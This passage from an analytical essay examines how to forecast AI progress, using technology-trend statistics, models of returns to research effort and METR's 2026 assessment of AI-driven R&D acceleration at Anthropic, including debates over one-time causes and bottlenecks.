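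Growth rates changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. For example, after a new class of superconducting materials appeared in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 kelvin to about 125 in two years and then kept rising. Grace's conclusion seems to conflict with the random walk, in which a shock does not help predict the later slope.

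Other jumps were followed by long periods without a new record. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have remained the largest ship by many measures for 40 years.

The 14 out of 15 figure shows that sharp changes in growth usually come with jumps, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump would need to know how often jumps bring lasting changes in growth. About 20 of the 38 trends had a jump of some kind, often more than one, so many jumps may have had no lasting effect on growth. Grace calls the finding a quick observation that needs checking. The hindcasts are better evidence about ordinary technologies, but Grace's cases are a reason not to rule out a trend break after an unusually large gain.

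Some of the jumps came from steady progress that the chart did not show. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range. When they reached that range in 1919, the record rose about fourfold. Someone who had followed both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump.

This way of measuring jumps doesn't suit AI. At METR's long-run pace, even ten years of progress is a 400,000-fold increase in the time horizon. The arrival of reasoning models brought a far smaller increase, yet it may have mattered a great deal. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

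### What carries over to AI

These records support a simple default for the next year or two: expect growth to continue from the current level at about its long-run rate. They also support very wide ranges beyond that. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic, with K roughly 0.51 · |μ|^0.72. METR's long-run trend has a growth rate of 1.29 on the same scale, which gives a K of about 0.6. With seven years of data and independent shocks, the error formula then gives these 95% ranges:

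| Years ahead | Expected doublings | 95% range | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0 to 3.7 | none to 13-fold |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.9 to 6.5 | 2-fold to 90-fold |
| 5 | 9.3 | 4 to 14.5 | about 20-fold to 20,000-fold |

The same figures give a rough test of whether the recent speed-up could be chance. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Over three years, that is 2.8 more doublings than the long-run pace would give, or a little under two standard deviations, which a random walk with an unchanged slope could produce. The 89-day pace since 2024 is harder to explain by chance. Over two years, it gives about 4.5 more doublings than the long-run pace, or more than three standard deviations. But people chose 2024 as the starting point after seeing the fast growth, and the latest horizons are very uncertain.

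In the hindcasts, forecasts based on longer periods of past data were more accurate, which is a reason to give the long-run slope more weight than the recent one. Computing is a partial exception, since Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. A constant growth rate may therefore be a good approximation only for a while.

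These estimates extrapolate beyond the data, because AI's growth rate is higher than that of any of the 66 technologies. The fastest was DNA sequencing, at 0.84. A different formula that fitted the same data about as well would put K near 1 instead of 0.6 and make every range wider. Seven yearly changes are also too few to estimate AI's own volatility reliably. Researchers have similar difficulties with other young technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* notes that experience curves for such technologies are hard to build because deployment data are lacking. For water electrolysis, *The structure of technological learning* finds that different reasonable models give materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

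Another problem is that the unit of measurement may not stay constant. Farmer and Lafond point out that a television's price is a poor measure of progress because televisions themselves have improved so much. A kilowatt-hour, by contrast, is the same in any year. METR measures in hours of human work, but its estimates shifted when it introduced a new task suite. A random-walk forecast that joined the old and new series without correcting for this would include the shift as real and permanent progress.

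Nearly all of these records track the cost of things people already knew how to make. A time horizon measures what AI can do at all, and success in predicting falling costs doesn't show that new abilities arrive as predictably. The closest match in AI is the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score, which Epoch AI estimates is falling far faster than any cost in the sample.

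## What changes when AI does the research

AI models now do part of the work of improving AI, unlike older technologies such as solar panels, which don't help anyone invent better ones. Computer chips are a partial exception, because engineers use computers to design them. Growth in AI may still need new techniques, since each method would level off and need a successor. But if more capable models find techniques faster, the supply of techniques rises with capability, and past rates of discovery become a poor guide to future ones. In the extreme case, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems would build more capable successors with little or no human help.

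### The returns to research effort

Economists often model research with a formula like the one Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons. In such a model, whether the feedback speeds up or fades depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total research ever done doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Therefore

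time for the next doubling = time for the last × 2^(1/r) / 2.

When r is 1, the larger workforce exactly makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and efficiency grows exponentially. The table shows one case with r below 1 and one with r above 1. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| Number of AI researchers, compared with the last | 2× | 2× |
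| Length of successive doublings, in months | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8 | 12, 15, 19, 24, 30 |
| Efficiency gain after five years | Unlimited | 12-fold |

With r at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after 58 months. Real software has limits, so this only means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. With r at 0.75, efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

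Even if r is below 1 and the feedback fades, automating research can make growth permanently faster, as long as the stock of chips keeps growing. Suppose research effort used to grow at the same rate as compute. Once AI does all the research, effort grows with both compute and efficiency, and the growth rate of efficiency settles at 1/(1 − r) times its old value. That is twice the old rate if r is 0.5 and four times the old rate if r is 0.75.

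Past growth gives a rough estimate of r, because in steady growth r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, transistor counts grew by 35% a year and the number of researchers by 7%, so r is about 5. For AI, suppose research effort grew as fast as OpenAI's total computing power, about fourfold a year. Published estimates that techniques improve efficiency 1.57-fold, 3.5-fold or tenfold a year then give r values of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.7. Staff numbers have probably grown more slowly than compute, so measuring effort in people would give higher values. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of the efficiency estimates by close to a factor of ten. Past data therefore can't establish whether r is above or below 1.

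### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, provides the most direct evidence that the feedback has started. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and past efficiency gains, headcounts, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

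thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate that left out the newest internal models was about 1.7.

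METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing and contributing to progress, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's work on research but calls the figure uncertain, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. By that estimate, if the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI's help supplies about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. That is a little under 40% of current progress. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

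AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

The finding surprised METR, which had expected diminishing returns and the need for more compute to prevent such an acceleration unless other inputs grew remarkably. METR explains this in its summary, published in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It adds that the estimate could be too high because Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

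The comparison with OpenAI makes that second reason more plausible. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so their progress should have sped up too. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds since late 2024. Anthropic may use AI better than OpenAI, or part of its acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals, which it can do only once.

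Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR itself suggests that Anthropic was either catching up or tuning its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced of it.

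### Causes that start a speed-up and then run out

According to Rodriguez's summary of METR's reasoning, a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the year-long acceleration, but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since.

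The argument works well for hiring. Suppose Anthropic had doubled its research effort overnight in October 2025, when techniques were improving efficiency 3.5-fold a year, and that r is 0.75. Efficiency would at first have grown twice as fast as before, but only 1.3 times as fast after six months and 1.1 times as fast after a year, because the larger staff would have used up the easier ideas sooner. With r at 1.5, efficiency would still have been growing 1.3 times as fast as before after a year. Sustaining the doubled pace would have required research effort to keep growing faster than before. METR also had figures on headcount and on which staff contributed which improvements, so it could check this explanation directly.

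New data is harder to dismiss. A single large purchase brings a one-time gain, but a developer can spend several times as much on expert-written problems every year. No published figures show whether Anthropic did. METR had historical figures on data efficiency, which might have answered the question.

The argument is weakest for breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, so one invention can keep producing gains for years. A new training method with the same property could have made Anthropic's trend steeper without any help from AI. Even techniques with a limited total gain can take a long time to deliver it. Second-generation DNA sequencing cut costs unusually fast for about four years, and deeper pipelining raised processors' clock speeds for 14 years. A year is therefore too short to rule out a one-time cause.

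METR's explanation also requires one cause to take over from another. If other causes supplied much of the acceleration in late 2025 and AI supplies most of it now, the effect of those other causes must have shrunk while AI's help grew. Successive techniques can overlap in this way without a visible dip. But confirming that this happened would require knowing when each cause contributed, and outsiders can't see that evidence.

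Ord suggests that part of the speedup has a one-time cause. Rodriguez reports him pointing out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. Over a year, that difference amounts to about six months of progress at the old pace. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the blogger forecastingaifutures estimated a jump of similar size, and thought it might be temporary if Anthropic's training compute then returned to its trend.

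Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding about compute. Training compute can grow at its previous average rate and still bend the trend line if one unusually large run falls early in a short period. thezvi replies that the newest internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace. Those models do make that pattern less likely, but a slope of 1.4 already allows for faster progress after the jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

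### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the roughly 100 pages METR submitted, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers go faster.

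Readers would need the missing evidence to tell a lasting cause from a temporary one. METR says the redacted material made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. That should carry some weight, since METR had expected no such acceleration and takes no money from AI companies. But METR also says that much of the material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them.

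The remaining public evidence about what caused the acceleration is weaker. The acceleration starts at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with AI being the cause. One Anthropic researcher credited the discovery of "very promising directions" to people giving Claude many ideas and seeing which ones worked. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

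METR gives such polls very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and framing, and partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued for interviews by a third party instead, preferably with staff who understand the different meanings of "more productive". METR's interviews partly followed this approach.

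OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If losing 30% of its compute cuts a team's output by at most 30%, a researcher who would give up no more than that thinks the agents multiply output by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The same reasoning for staff gives about 1.7. These are also opinions, and from another company, but they are far closer to METR's twofold estimate than to a factor of 12.

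### Work that AI can't speed up

Productivity estimates vary so much partly because AI speeds up some parts of research and not others. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

times as fast. Suppose half of a researcher's time goes on code. Making the code ten times as fast to write speeds up the research 1.8-fold, and even instant code would only double it. A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR makes the same point about code itself: if the other half of the work is a strict bottleneck, a team can't usefully produce more than twice as much code as before.

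*My picture of the present in AI* applied this reasoning to a whole company. It estimated that engineering had become 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress had become only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the relevant labour, finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments, and progress also depends on larger training runs and more data.

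The reasoning is sound, but AI's share of the work has been growing. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but after METR's assessment he said he had been seriously wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI still thinks work that is hard to automate could hold back progress as it takes up more of researchers' time, and that compute could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

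Compute is the more serious limit, because AI researchers can't create chips by working faster. If every new technique needs a certain amount of experimental compute, doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips only lengthens the queue for experiments. In that case r is of little use for predicting the speed of progress, since its effect depends on extra researchers being able to do useful work.

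Better researchers can get more from the same chips because they waste fewer experiments, catching bugs earlier and choosing more promising ideas. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so doubling efficiency lets the same chips train twice as many models of a given ability. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in an earlier post by thezvi, says that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from gains in compute efficiency. But small experiments help only if their results hold for large models. If researchers have to test each idea near the largest scale, they will use the saved compute to run bigger tests instead of more tests.

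As with the Transformer, the largest efficiency gains may appear only at scale. If so, historical estimates of r count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, and AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would make slower progress than those estimates imply. The stock is actually growing, and these gains continue as it grows, but AI can speed them up only by speeding up the supply of compute. It may do so indirectly, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). That route is slow because it depends on building data centres.

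Training time also delays runaway growth, because a developer can't use a new model for research until it exists. Suppose r is 1.5, as in the left-hand column of the table, but a new generation of AI researchers arrives only once a year. Efficiency then improves about 41-fold in five years instead of becoming infinite. Its growth still accelerates, from 0.75 doublings in the first year to about one in the third and 1.5 in the fifth, because each generation is larger and does more before the next one arrives.

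Training time doesn't seem to be holding Anthropic back yet either. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. But the runs may have overlapped, so one model could have contributed little to the next, and they may have shared the same pre-training. Developers can also improve a model between generations with more reinforcement learning or better tools. Pressure to train for longer could make training time more of a constraint, because researchers can't easily add techniques they discover halfway through a nine-month run.

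METR tentatively expects that nothing will greatly slow progress in the next 12 months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this view. The bottleneck arguments are still strong for the longer run, but they failed to predict what happened in the past year.

### A gain that comes only once

Automation of research is limited because a company can automate each part of the work only once. Earlier in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. While that share is rising, research speeds up whatever the value of r. If AI did its part almost instantly, research would go twice as fast with half the work automated, four times as fast with three-quarters and ten times as fast with 90%. The pace would rise year after year and look like runaway feedback, even if r were 0.75.

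Once AI did all the research, there would be nothing left to automate, so further automation could no longer add to growth. Reinforcement learning raised the same problem when it was catching up with pre-training. Progress would keep accelerating if r were above 1, but if r were below 1, growth would settle at a rate set by the growth of compute. That rate could still be well above today's.

We therefore can't yet tell whether Anthropic's acceleration is a lasting trend or a new one-time gain. The acceleration is probably real, and AI probably accounts for a good part of it, so the supply of techniques has begun to depend on the models. A single burst of extra effort in late 2025 is a poor explanation, because most of its effect should have worn off by now. But we would expect AI's help to be rising at this stage whether r is above or below 1. We could tell the two cases apart if AI's share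 of the work stopped growing for a year or so while compute grew at its usual rate. Better models could then keep the pace rising if r is well above 1, but the pace should level off or fall back if r is below 1.
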